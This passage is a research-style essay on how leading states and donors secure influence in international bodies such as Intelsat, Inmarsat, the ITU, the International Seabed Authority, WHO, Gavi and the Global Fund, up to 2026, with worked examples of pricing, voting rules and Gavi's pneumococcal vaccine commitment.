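When Intelsat's permanent agreement came into force in 1973, the United States lost its power to block decisions alone. The network kept growing for years, but its leading members gradually found other ways to get almost everything it offered. In 2001 the members turned it into a private company. The same countries have stayed in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, although each of its 194 members has one vote and none has a veto. A rich country can buy or build another satellite, but it can't keep other countries off its frequencies unless they follow the same rules.

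### Competition from satellites and cables

Intelsat's first competitors served one country each. Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, an American company followed in 1974 and Indonesia in 1976. Regional systems followed in the 1980s, and Forethought lists Europe's Eutelsat and the Arab countries' Arabsat among them. The 1973 agreement's test of "significant" economic harm was vague because the negotiators chose the word as a compromise between "substantial" and "any" and didn't define it. Intelsat judged each case separately and let the regional systems go ahead.

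Private American satellites threatened Intelsat more, because they would compete for traffic across the oceans. About half of all Intelsat traffic began or ended in the United States, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*. In the early 1980s several companies asked the American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for permission to compete. Intelsat campaigned for two years in Congress and the executive branch to prevent this, according to Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act*. But in November 1984 the president approved separate international systems. Reagan (1984), in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2*, called them "required in the national interest", one of the grounds on which the 1962 Communications Satellite Act allowed them.

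American officials kept some protection for Intelsat. The new systems could not connect to the public telephone network, so they were mostly limited to television and private business lines. Each also needed approval from at least one foreign authority. They also had to avoid significant economic harm to Intelsat (U.S. Code, 2011). PanAmSat launched the first private transoceanic satellite in 1988, and the American government loosened the telephone restrictions during the 1990s.

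The United States kept its seat in Intelsat and its share of the revenue while American companies built an alternative. It did not have to leave the organization or win a vote there to do any of this.

Undersea cables then took much of the telephone traffic. In 1965 long submarine cables had 2,006 circuits and Intelsat had 240. By 1982 Intelsat had almost caught up, with 42,253 circuits to the cables' 44,509. The Cato Institute reproduces these figures from a study for Orion, which wanted to compete with Intelsat. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls at once, nearly as many as the whole Intelsat network in 1982.

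### The cost of uniform prices

Intelsat charged the same price for the same service on every route, so revenue from busy routes helped pay for remote ones. Suppose it provides 900 circuits on busy routes at a cost of 4 each, and 100 on remote routes at a cost of 14 each. Its total cost is 5,000, and it breaks even at a price of 5. A rival serving only the busy routes can charge 4.50 and make a profit. If Intelsat matches that price everywhere, it loses 500. If it keeps its price and loses half of its busy circuits, its average cost rises to about 5.80, which gives the remaining customers more reason to leave.

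Something like this happened in the 1990s. According to Forethought, competition forced Intelsat to lower its prices in developed countries, and the pricing rule extended the cuts to developing countries, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. Developed countries had less and less reason to support this arrangement. After the Cold War, the United States also cared less about using satellites to win over developing countries.

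| What Intelsat gave its leading members | Where they could get it by the 1990s |
|---|---|
| Links between continents | Private satellites and fibre-optic cables |
| Links within a country or region | Domestic and regional satellites |
| Technology and orders for industry | National space programmes and European rockets |
| An advantage over the Soviet Union | Nowhere, but they no longer needed it |

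Congress also pressed Intelsat to privatise. A 2000 law required the FCC, when granting licences, to consider whether Intelsat was privatising in a way that helped competition, and limited Intelsat's expansion until it did (U.S. Code 2004). In July 2001 the members transferred the satellites to a private company in return for shares. They kept a small treaty organisation to ensure that the company continued to serve poor and remote countries, which had fewer alternatives. SES, a Luxembourg satellite operator, bought the company in 2025.

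### Inmarsat and the Soviet Union

Intelsat's voting rules suited countries that made many international telephone calls, and the Soviet Union had stayed out. It did join Inmarsat, the International Maritime Satellite Organization, which was set up in 1979 to connect ships by satellite. The United Nations list of parties dates the Soviet acceptance to 13 March 1979.

Inmarsat also tied votes to investment and investment to use, but its measure of use favoured countries with large fleets. The *Amendments To The Operating Agreement On The International Maritime Satellite Organization (Inmarsat)* set out a later version of the method, which includes aircraft. Half of each call counted towards the country responsible for the ship and half towards the country on land. If Soviet ships exchanged 100 minutes of calls with Britain, each country would be credited with 50. A country whose ships and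 aircraft accounted for more than 20 times as much use as its territory could ask for a smaller share. This helped countries such as Liberia, which register many foreign-owned ships and might not want to pay for all their calls.

The Soviet Union started with about 14% of the investment, second to the United States, which had about 23%. The 22-member council had 18 seats for the largest investors and four for members elected to balance the regions and take account of developing countries.

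These terms were much better for Moscow than Intelsat's, but they may not have been the main reason it joined. The Soviet Union had a large merchant fleet and no maritime satellite system of its own. It also already belonged to the UN's shipping agency, through which governments negotiated the treaty, whereas the United States and its allies had written the first Intelsat agreements without Soviet involvement.

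Inmarsat faced competition despite its wider membership, and its members privatised it in 1999, two years before Intelsat was privatised. But governments continued to oversee its distress service. A ship in trouble needs other ships and rescue centres to listen on the same system, which no fleet can arrange on its own.

### Why the leading states stayed in the ITU

Protection from radio interference depends even more on other countries. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area can make each other's signals useless. The ITU keeps a register of who may use which frequencies and, for satellites, in which orbits. An entry protects its holder only because other governments consult the register before they license transmitters.

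Better technology made the joining condition harder to meet for Intelsat's leading members by improving their outside option, but it has the opposite effect in the radio-spectrum system, because the register is more valuable to a country with more satellites. Suppose a satellite is worth 10 to its owner with a clear signal and 5 if others ignore its rights, and following the rules costs 1 per satellite. A country with 10 satellites gains 40 from being in the system, and one with 1,000 gains 4,000. A leading state could try to protect its satellites through separate agreements, but satellites in low orbits pass over most of the world, so it would need a great many agreements.

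In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations, but the ITU was not among them. *ITU Calls for Spectrum Work to Support Lunar Missions* (Jewett, 2026) reports that in November members adopted a resolution strengthening the ITU's role in radio communications around the Moon.

Governments can stay in the ITU while ignoring decisions they dislike, because it has no power to punish them. In 2024 its Radio Regulations Board asked Russia to stop interference with European satellites after measurements traced the interference to Russian territory. The board also asked the United States and Norway, which had filed for parts of SpaceX's Starlink network, to stop its service in Iran, where the government had not authorised it. Starlink terminals continued to work there. Weak enforcement could explain why governments stay, since membership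 places little burden on them. But it doesn't explain why operators, who want the protection, spend years negotiating over interference and hurry to launch satellites before their rights expire.

### How a satellite filing works

1. **Notice.** A company cannot file for itself. It asks a government to send the ITU a description of the planned satellites, including their orbits, frequencies and power. The date on which the ITU receives a complete request for coordination determines the system's place in the queue.
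2. **Coordination.** The ITU publishes the request, and governments with earlier filings usually have four months to say that they expect interference. The newcomer then negotiates with them. It may have to reduce its power, change frequencies or avoid transmitting towards certain places.
3. **Registration.** The government submits the final details. ITU staff check them against the treaty rules and the coordination requirements before entering them in the Master International Frequency Register. Later systems must then avoid causing harmful interference to this one.
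4. **Launch.** The operator must start using the frequencies within seven years of the original filing or lose its rights. A large constellation must also have 10% of its satellites in orbit within nine years, 50% within 12 and all of them within 14, as Forrester (2026), in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*, explains.

A government can file for a satellite system before it has the rockets to launch it. Forrester reports that China has filed for 244,000 satellites, although it has only an estimated 1,300 to 1,900 in orbit. It would need 24,400 of the newly filed satellites in orbit to meet the nine-year deadline. Until then, anyone who wants to use the same orbits and frequencies must coordinate with China, even if China has launched none of the new satellites.

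An operator that misses a deadline can keep part of its filing. If it misses the nine-year target, it keeps rights for up to ten times as many satellites as it has launched. If China had 5,000 in orbit by then, it could keep rights for 50,000. The rule discourages empty claims, but a country with a large launch industry can still reserve much more than it is ready to use.

### What developing countries asked for

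The first-come, first-served rule favours countries that can build satellites early. It caused the most resentment over the geostationary orbit, a single ring above the equator. If satellites using the same frequencies are spaced two degrees apart, the ring has room for 180 of them, and any one country is visible from only some of those positions. By the 1970s, developing countries feared that the best positions would be taken before they could afford a satellite.

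In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, Colombia, Indonesia, Kenya and other equatorial countries claimed sovereignty over the geostationary orbit above their territory. Most other governments rejected this because the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids national claims in space. Developing countries had more success demanding guaranteed access to the orbit, which did not require owning it. They had enough votes in the ITU to put this demand on the agenda, and the advanced countries needed their cooperation to limit radio interference.

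ITU conferences in 1985 and 1988 produced a plan that gave every member at least one geostationary position, with 800 megahertz of spectrum to cover its own territory. A country could keep its allotment without launching anything. But the plan mostly set aside frequencies that satellites hardly used, and the most popular frequencies remained first come, first served. A national allotment was also hard to turn into a business, because a satellite could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a small country rarely had enough customers to pay for one that served only its own territory. The allotments kept poorer countries from being shut out completely, but gave them little of the technology or money they needed to use the orbit.

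Some small countries found a way to profit from the ordinary rules. Tonga filed for 16 geostationary positions in the late 1980s. After other governments objected, it obtained a handful and leased some to satellite companies. In 2021 Rwanda filed for a constellation of about 337,000 satellites. Any government can join the queue cheaply, but it needs a company with the money to launch before the deadline.

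### Large constellations and rule disputes

The largest constellations now use low orbits, where satellites move across the sky and can interfere with geostationary ones. ITU rules limit how strong a signal low-orbit systems can direct at geostationary networks and their ground stations. SpaceX argues that these limits, which are more than 20 years old, needlessly reduce its capacity. Many owners of geostationary satellites want to keep the limits. Both sides have a lot at stake, because looser limits would let a constellation serve more customers with the same satellites but would give existing systems less protection.

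Members change such rules at a World Radiocommunication Conference every few years, and China will host the next in 2027. Neenan (2026) reports in *U.S. Finalizes Spectrum Positions Early for WRC* that American regulators finished their positions unusually early to gather support for their satellite priorities. They plan to promote the FCC's rules for sharing frequencies between satellites as a model for other countries. In *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, Kane and Scherer (2026) also want more frequencies for satellites, and warn that China and other competitors will push for rules that hurt American interests. The United States and China are competing for norm influence inside the ITU, where neither can outvote the smaller members.

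Another dispute concerns satellites that connect directly to ordinary mobile phones. According to *Regulators look to WRC-27 for direct-to-device rules* (de Looper, 2026), they currently rely on an experimental ITU rule, and regulators from Spain, Britain and the United States want a permanent one. American companies lead in this service, but being first isn't enough to secure lasting protection for it, because phone networks on the ground use many of the same frequencies and each government decides who may use them in its territory.

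Companies can join the ITU's technical work as sector members, usually for tens of thousands of Swiss francs a year. They cannot vote at treaty conferences, though some attend as part of national delegations. Their engineers contribute to the study groups whose findings governments use when they set limits, and they can see early what rivals are proposing. A company whose design already meets a new limit avoids the expense of changing its satellites, so even a small technical decision can justify the fee.

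Companies from powerful countries do not always get their way. In July 2026 the ITU rejected a request from Globalstar, an American operator, for an extension for a constellation it had licensed through France, according to the headline of SatNews' *ITU Rejects Globalstar Extension Request for French-Licensed HIBLEO Fleet* (2026).

### The seabed without the United States

Deep-sea mining falls between these two cases. A company with suitable ships can collect minerals from the international seabed without help from other countries, but its rights to a site are secure only if others respect its claim. The United States has never joined the International Seabed Authority, which grants those rights, even though other governments rewrote its rules to meet American objections.

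In 1982 the United States objected to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea's provisions on seabed minerals, technology transfer and compulsory dispute settlement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An additional agreement in 1994 removed many of the mining provisions that industrial countries disliked, including the requirement that mining companies transfer technology to the International Seabed Authority or to developing countries. The agreement also reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the country that had the largest economy when the convention came into force, according to UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Amendment*. That country was the United States, and because the date is fixed, the seat would remain American even if China's economy became larger. The five biggest contributors to the budget, which would include the United States, would also sit on a powerful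 finance committee.

President Bill Clinton's government signed the agreement on these terms, but joining required the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recommended approval in *Senate Executive Report 110-9* (2007), but the full Senate never voted. The 1994 terms satisfied the American negotiators without weighted voting, which weakens Forethought's suggestion that the Authority lost the United States because it refused weighted voting. Senate opponents disliked the convention for wider reasons, including limits on American sovereignty. The United States could also use most of the convention's navigation rights without joining, because other countries accepted them as customary law.

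The United States lost little by staying out of the International Seabed Authority while nobody was ready to mine the seabed. It attends the Authority's meetings as an observer, with no vote and no right to a mining contract (Congressional Research Service 2024). By 2025 the government wanted a supply of minerals that did not depend on China, and it decided to issue more permits under a 1980 American law.

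In *Executive Order 14285*, Trump (2025) told officials to speed up licences for exploration and permits for commercial mining in international waters. He also asked for a study of how countries might share the benefits, which suggests that the government saw some value in offering other countries a share. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) let companies apply for the licence and the permit at once. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) reports that 24,156 of the 24,441 comments on the change opposed it or seabed mining generally, though most came from organised campaigns.

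The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary. NOAA certified its exploration application, a step before issuing a licence, and conservation groups sued over the decision on 30 September. In *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity accuses the agency of withholding documents that the public had a right to see. The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

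In November the government also awarded its first seabed exploration leases in American waters, where the Seabed Authority has no role. A company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

In international waters, American permits could conflict with rights that the Authority has already granted. A Mongabay analysis in The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size* found that, in the main mining region between Hawaii and Mexico, the areas companies had requested or received from the United States were about half as large as those the Authority had designated for mining. Some of the US areas overlap with the Authority's existing contracts, and others with areas it has reserved to benefit developing countries. An American permit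 can keep other American companies away from a site, but it does not bind a Chinese or European company with a contract from the Authority.

The Metals Company seems to value both kinds of rights. Two of its subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts from the Authority. After the parent company sought American approval, the Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors had breached their obligations. Both subsidiaries then brought cases against the Authority, and a tribunal issued temporary orders on 18 July 2026 without settling the dispute, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). If American approval were a complete substitute, the company would have less reason to defend its position with the Authority.

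The Authority has not finished its rules for commercial deep-sea mining, and more than 40 governments oppose allowing it for now, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The Authority's council delayed the rules again in July. No company has begun commercial deep-sea mining, so nobody yet knows whether banks and metal buyers in the Authority's member countries would accept minerals mined under an American permit.

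## Donor seats and guaranteed vaccine markets in global health, 2000 to 2026

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, gives each member state one vote. Until the United States left in January 2026, it owed 22% of the members' regular dues, while the smallest and poorest members owed 0.001% each for the same vote. WHO could not offer its largest funders a veto or extra votes, so they found another way to control how it spent their money. Two newer bodies, Gavi and the Global Fund, gave donors seats on their boards. Gavi also used donors' money to promise vaccine makers a market.

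### Earmarked money at WHO

WHO members pay dues based mainly on national income, and their annual assembly decides how to spend them. In the 1980s the United States and other large payers insisted that total dues rise no faster than inflation, and in the 1990s members ended even increases for inflation. Voluntary gifts filled the gap, growing from about a fifth of WHO's money in the early 1970s to more than half by the early 1990s. Donors earmark most of these gifts for a particular disease, programme or country. In 2020–21 they earmarked nearly nine-tenths of the money they gave voluntarily.

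Earmarked donations can affect an institution's spending more than its members' votes do. Suppose members vote to divide 100 in dues equally between polio and heart disease, and donors then add 300, reserving 240 for polio and 60 for other work. Polio gets 290 of the 400. If members objected and moved all their dues to heart disease, polio would still get 240, or 60% of the total.

In 2022–23 the United States gave WHO about $1.28 billion, Germany about $860 million and the Gates Foundation about $830 million. The foundation, which has no vote in the assembly, gave more than any government except those two. Much of its money went to polio eradication, for years one of WHO's largest programmes.

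Donors earmarked money partly because parliaments like to see what it bought, and a polio campaign is easier to measure than general support. But the large donors also held down the dues that all members could vote on while giving more money that they controlled themselves, which suggests that control was part of why they paid.

Members have tried to reverse the trend. In 2022 they agreed to raise dues in steps to half of WHO's core budget by 2030–31, and they approved increases of 20% in 2023 and again in 2025. The core budget for 2026–27 is $4.2 billion, cut from a planned $5.3 billion. Dues would have covered about a third of that budget if the United States were a paying member, but without US dues they cover about a quarter.

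### WHO's 2016 rules on companies and foundations

In May 2016, after years of negotiation, WHO's members adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors. It covers companies, charitable foundations, universities and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Many developing countries and health campaigners had feared that companies would use gifts and partnerships to influence medical standards.

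The rules are strictest for companies. WHO may not work with the tobacco or arms industries, and companies may not lend it staff. It generally may not take money for a project from a company with a direct commercial interest in the result, though there are exceptions for developing products and running clinical trials. For example, a firm that makes a diabetes drug could not pay for WHO's guideline on treating diabetes. WHO also publishes a register of the organisations it works with, with information on who funds them.

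Foundations face fewer restrictions. Their gifts must fit the programme that member states have approved, but that programme covers almost any major disease, and the rules don't limit how much one foundation can give. In January 2017 the Gates Foundation gained official relations with WHO under the framework, which allows it to attend and speak at governing meetings but not vote. The framework does not cover governments' earmarks. It therefore protects WHO fairly well against a company buying a favourable standard, but hardly at all against a large donor deciding which diseases get attention.

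### Who sits on the newer boards

Gavi, a public-private alliance based in Geneva, pools donors' money to help poorer countries buy vaccines. It began in 2000 with a $750 million pledge from the Gates Foundation. The Global Fund, created in 2002, pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Neither gives every country a vote. The table combines Gavi's October 2025 list of board seats with the list in the Global Fund's *Constituencies*.

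| Who holds the votes | Gavi | Global Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 5 | 8 |
| Recipient governments | 5 | 7 |
| Gates Foundation (Gavi) or all private foundations (Global Fund) | 1 | 1 |
| Companies | 2 | 1 |
| NGOs and affected communities | 1 | 3 |
| WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank | 3 | 0 |
| Research institutes | 1 | 0 |
| Independent individuals | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 20 |

Most governments share a seat with several others. At the Global Fund, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan each have their own.

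The Global Fund's board tries to reach consensus. If it votes, a proposal needs two-thirds of the donor group and two-thirds of the implementer group, a rule that also applies to choosing the executive director. Each group has ten votes. Foundations and companies vote with the donor governments, and NGOs and communities vote with the recipients. With everyone present, a proposal needs seven votes in each group, so four members of either group can block it even if the whole other group supports it. If all twenty voted together under a two-thirds rule, blocking would take seven.

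A single donor has no such protection. The United States, the largest donor, has provided about a third of the Global Fund's money but has one vote. In February 2026 the board approved $260 million for what it calls catalytic investments, which include advocacy for groups at high risk of infection. In *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting*, Djoko Kamgain cites anonymous sources who said that the United States did not support the decision. If they are right, the United States failed to stop a decision it disliked, whereas in Intelsat's early years it could block such decisions.

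Donor governments and recipient governments have only five votes each on Gavi's board. If all 27 members voted on a decision that required a two-thirds majority, blocking it would take ten votes, so either group would need five allies. The nine independent members, whom the board chooses for their skills, could therefore decide a dispute between the two groups.

The Gates Foundation's seat at Gavi is unusually secure. Gavi's by-laws name it, along with WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank, as an organisation that can keep a seat until it gives notice. Donor governments, by contrast, divide five seats among themselves according to what they pledge. The foundation can therefore keep its vote even if it gives less, as the leading nuclear countries can at the IAEA.

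Vaccine makers have been on Gavi's board since its first meeting. They have two seats, one for manufacturers from industrialised countries and one for those from developing countries. In June 2026 a Gavi (2026) committee recommended Mahima Datla, who runs the Indian manufacturer Biological E, for the developing-country seat. The companies know how long it takes to build a factory and what would persuade them to build one, but they also sell to Gavi. WHO's 2016 rules do not apply to Gavi, which is a separate Swiss foundation. Gavi's board members are supposed to withdraw from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. This requirement is easier to apply to a vote on a company's own contract than to the company's influence on general purchasing policy, which might benefit all manufacturers.

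### A promise to buy vaccines

Gavi's largest offer to companies was a guaranteed subsidy for pneumococcal vaccines. Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis, which kill many young children in poor countries. By the late 2000s, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had vaccines that they could sell in rich countries for many times what poor countries could pay. They had little reason to build extra factories to supply poor countries that might never buy.

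*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder 2020) describes this as a hold-up problem. In a hypothetical case, a factory costs $300 million and can make 300 million doses for $1.50 each. Once the factory exists, a buyer can offer $2 a dose, and the company will accept because it earns 50 cents on each. But that adds up to only $150 million, half the cost of the factory. A company that expects this will not build the factory, but it has a reason to build if donors promise in advance to pay more than $2.50 a dose.

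In an advance market commitment, donors make a binding promise to subsidise purchases of a product before firms build the capacity to supply it. Six donors committed $1.5 billion to the first one, which opened in 2009. Italy promised $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million and Russia $80 million. Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million each. Gavi sets out the main terms:

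- The target was 200 million doses a year, and each company that took part promised to supply a fixed part of that for ten years.
- The company could charge no more than a base price of $3.50 a dose, which Gavi and the recipient country paid together.
- The company earned a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the 200 million doses. It received this money as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of its supply.

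Pfizer and GSK each signed a contract in March 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the target, so each company earned 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Each would supply 300 million doses over ten years. The $225 million was enough to add $3.50 a dose for about 64 million of them, so each company received $7 a dose for those and $3.50 for the other 236 million.

(300 million × $3.50 + $225 million) / 300 million = $4.25 a dose

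The true average was lower because both companies later reduced their base prices. GSK's base price was $3.05 from 2017 onward. If GSK delivered at the same pace as the two 2010 contracts combined, its average price under this contract was about $4.01.

Paying the subsidy first helped companies recover the cost of their factories early. They still took some risk, because the donors' promise protected them much more against low prices than against low demand. The standard contract guaranteed purchases of only 20%, 15% and 10% of the agreed quantity in its first three years.

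Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists all the contracts up to 2020, not only the first.

| Signed | Company | Doses promised a year | Base price at signing | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 30 million each | $3.50 | $450 million |
| December 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 18 million each | $3.50 | $270 million |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $3.40 | $180 million |
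| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $3.40 | $195 million |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

These promises total 175 million doses a year, or 87.5% of the target, and committed the same share of the fund, $1.31 billion. Pfizer and GSK received all but $75 million of that amount.

### What the commitment achieved

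Supply grew quickly, from 5.5 million doses delivered under the contracts in 2010 to 176 million scheduled for 2017, but more slowly than planned. In July 2013 the contracts provided for 115 million doses in 2014 and 140 million in 2015. Gavi later revised these figures to 88.8 million and 119.5 million to reflect actual supply and demand. According to the MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, demand at times exceeded what manufacturers could supply.

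Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, count three vaccines and more than 150 million immunised children in the programme's first ten years, and estimate that it saved 700,000 lives. These figures do not show how many children would have been vaccinated without the commitment. Gavi could instead have spent the same $1.5 billion on vaccines through ordinary contracts.

The economists tried to estimate the difference by comparing pneumococcal vaccine with vaccines that Gavi bought without such a commitment, such as the one against rotavirus. Coverage with pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi's countries caught up with the rest of the world sooner. *Unjournal Evals*, a public review, points out that the paper's estimates of the benefit depend on spreadsheet calculations. The comparison between vaccines is useful but cannot isolate the subsidy's effect, because the vaccines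 also differ in their supply problems and in how much governments want them.

The commitment did much less to bring in new manufacturers. UNICEF, which buys vaccines for Gavi, left part of the expected demand out of the early contracts to save room for competitors, but none qualified for ten years. The Serum Institute obtained WHO's quality approval in December 2019 and its contract six months later. Its base price of $2 was 31% below Pfizer's lowest price at the time, $2.90.

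### Did donors overpay?

The MSF Access Campaign says donors paid too much. In its view, the original ceiling of $3.50 might have been lower if manufacturers had shared more data on their costs and if Gavi had involved more people with industry experience. It adds that Pfizer and GSK lowered their prices by only about 15% over the decade. The vaccine remained one of the most expensive that Gavi supported, which is a problem for countries that lose Gavi's help when their incomes rise far enough.

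The two companies had also finished most of their research before the donors made their promise, so the donors were not paying them to invent anything. The vaccines were "at the brink of market entry", according to The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020).

The economists reply that a vaccine does little for poor countries unless someone has built the capacity to make enough of it. Kremer and colleagues find that the best design for an advance market commitment depends heavily on how far along the product is. When research is nearly complete, donors should pay mainly for capacity, so it mattered that companies earned their share of this fund by promising to supply a set quantity. Setting the price too low may also be worse than setting it too high, because an overpaid company still delivers vaccines, while an underpaid one may stay away.

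Both arguments fit the hypothetical factory. The company would build it for an average of $4.25 a dose, but it would also build it for $2.60, which would save the donors almost $500 million. Donors who don't know the company's costs can't tell whether the lower price is enough, and the company gains by letting them think it isn't.

Under its contract, the Serum Institute receives an average of $2.75 a dose, including the subsidy. This suggests that the prices of the late 2010s, still around $3, were well above what an efficient manufacturer needed. It is weak evidence of what Pfizer or GSK would have accepted in 2010, because the Gates Foundation had helped to pay for the development of the Serum Institute's vaccine, and production started ten years later.

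The base price also involved more money than the subsidy that gave the programme its name. Pfizer and GSK contracted to supply 1.65 billion doses in total, so every 50 cents on the base price was worth up to $825 million to them. The donors probably overpaid somewhat, and they could best have saved money by setting a lower price ceiling, or one that fell automatically over time.

The programme may still have been a good use of money compared with aid in other fields. Purchases in its first decade cost somewhat more than $4 billion, including the subsidy. If the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, that is very roughly $6,000 per life, before the cost of giving the injections. But without knowing the lowest price Pfizer and GSK would have accepted, nobody can say how many more children the same money could have reached.

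The companies promised a quantity and a maximum price in a binding contract, and the donors' payments depended on delivery. Governments that give money to Gavi in return for influence have no agreement this precise.

### American money and Gavi's board, 2025 and 2026

The United States helped found Gavi and provided 13% of its funding over the years, recently about $300 million a year. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the country would stop paying, accusing Gavi of ignoring vaccine safety. He gave no evidence for this, according to KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*, a Reuters report. Kennedy's main concern was thiomersal, a mercury-based preservative. Many studies have found no harm from it in vaccines, and it lets clinics use multi-dose vials, which are cheaper to make, ship and store.

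Gavi was raising money for 2026–2030 at the time. It had asked for $11.9 billion and secured a little over $9 billion, according to *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025) by KFF, a health research group. Other rich governments had also cut their aid.

The United States then lost its seat on Gavi's board when its representative's term ended in December 2025. Gavi told Devex's *Scoop* that donors allocate their seats by financial commitments and that the United States had not made one. From January 2026 the board included a donor group led by the European Commission, which had previously shared Germany's seat.

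On 29 July 2026 the United States agreed to release $600 million to Gavi, covering two years. HHS, the American health department, listed what it had obtained. Gavi would "make every effort" to replace four kinds of vaccine containing thiomersal with thiomersal-free versions. It had already stopped promoting and buying COVID-19 vaccines for routine programmes, cut its staff in Geneva and reduced its funding for partners, including WHO. The United States said it expected to return to Gavi's board and that none of its money could go to WHO through Gavi. This last condition mattered because Gavi had been one of WHO's largest funders, giving it about $480 million in 2022–23.

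The United States made its demands openly. To meet them, poorer countries may have to pay more for vaccines without the preservative, and manufacturers need to expand production before enough are available. But Gavi promised only to try to meet the demands, subject to decisions by its board and the countries concerned. It had also begun supporting one of the replacements, a single vaccine against six diseases, before the dispute was settled.

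It is also unclear how much Gavi's promises influenced the release of the money. Congress had already approved it. Health Policy Watch reported that senators from both parties, led by Susan Collins and Patty Murray, had pressed the administration to pay it. The White House may have needed a concession from Gavi to be able to yield to this pressure.

The American government secured these promises while it had no vote at Gavi. A seat would have given it one of 27 votes, shared with Australia and South Korea, but by withholding $300 million a year it could demand changes that it would have struggled to win on the board. It still asked for the seat back. Under Gavi's rule that seats follow pledges, the United States lost its seat for not paying, but this did little to reduce the influence it had from being able to withhold the money. KFF's August 2026 summary did not yet show the seat restored.

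Gavi's other changes gave recipient countries a larger role. In July 2026 the board chose Ethiopia's health minister, Mekdes Daba, as its vice-chair, a post previously held by a UNICEF official. It also approved up to $100 million in relief for countries in crisis that cannot pay their share of vaccine costs, and a $250 million emergency fund, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. Each country now has its own vaccine budget and no longer competes for money on a first-come, first-served basis. In November, Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, wrote in a Gavi article that the funding gap had narrowed but difficult measures were still necessary. Gavi had 33% fewer staff than a year earlier, though it expected to deliver more than a billion doses in 2026.

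### Less money at the Global Fund

The Global Fund also lost funding, but the United States kept contributing and kept its seat on the board. In November 2025 donors initially pledged $11.34 billion against a target of $18 billion. The United States pledged $4.6 billion, down from as much as $6 billion in the previous round. In February 2026 the board set aside $10.52 billion for three years of country grants, about a fifth less than in the previous period.

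Under the Global Fund's by-laws, new donors that pledge at least $10 million but belong to no voting group share one non-voting seat. A government can join a voting group after it has given more than a set amount in two successive funding rounds. The Global Fund designed this rule to reward donors that keep giving.

### New private donors

Private money has replaced a small part of what governments withdrew. In November 2026 Gavi announced that GiveWell, an American organisation that directs donations to charities it considers cost-effective, would provide up to $214 million for malaria vaccines, more than two-thirds of what the United States had been paying Gavi each year. International Health Policies' *IHP news 909* (2026) criticised health leaders for welcoming this and other gifts from technology fortunes without asking about the political power behind them. Its editor, Kristof Decoster,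 would prefer to see health funded through fairer taxes and debt cancellation.

More donors can make an institution less dependent on any one of them. Gavi would have been in a weaker position against Washington without other sources of money. GiveWell has no seat of its own on Gavi's board, but its gift is only for malaria vaccines, so Gavi cannot use it to replace American money for other diseases.

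## Virus samples in return for vaccines, 2007 to 2026

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For decades countries sent theirs for free to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates, and the network passed suitable viruses on to manufacturers. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more people there than in any other country. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company, CSL, was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without Indonesia's permission. In a pandemic, rich countries would probably outbid Indonesia for such a vaccine.

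Indonesia could bargain because richer countries could not get samples of its H5N1 virus elsewhere. H5N1 had split into several lineages, and a vaccine made from a Vietnamese virus might protect poorly against the Indonesian one. WHO's conduct also helped Indonesia's case. Its 2005 guidelines told laboratories to ask a country's permission before passing its viruses to outsiders, but the laboratories had not always asked. But refusing to share samples put Indonesians at risk too. Foreign laboratories were watching for mutations that would let the virus spread easily between people, and Indonesia might well have been the first country to suffer from one.

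In May 2007 WHO's members agreed to negotiate new rules. Indonesia's fears about supply proved justified in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, because rich countries had ordered most of the vaccine in advance. WHO collected donations and sent 78 million doses to 77 countries, but many arrived after the pandemic had peaked. In 2011 the members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which companies that receive the viruses must provide something in return.

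### How the influenza framework works

1. A country that finds an influenza virus capable of causing a pandemic sends samples to WHO's network. Laboratories inside the network exchange viruses under one standard contract, as Wageningen University & Research's *PIP Framework* explains.
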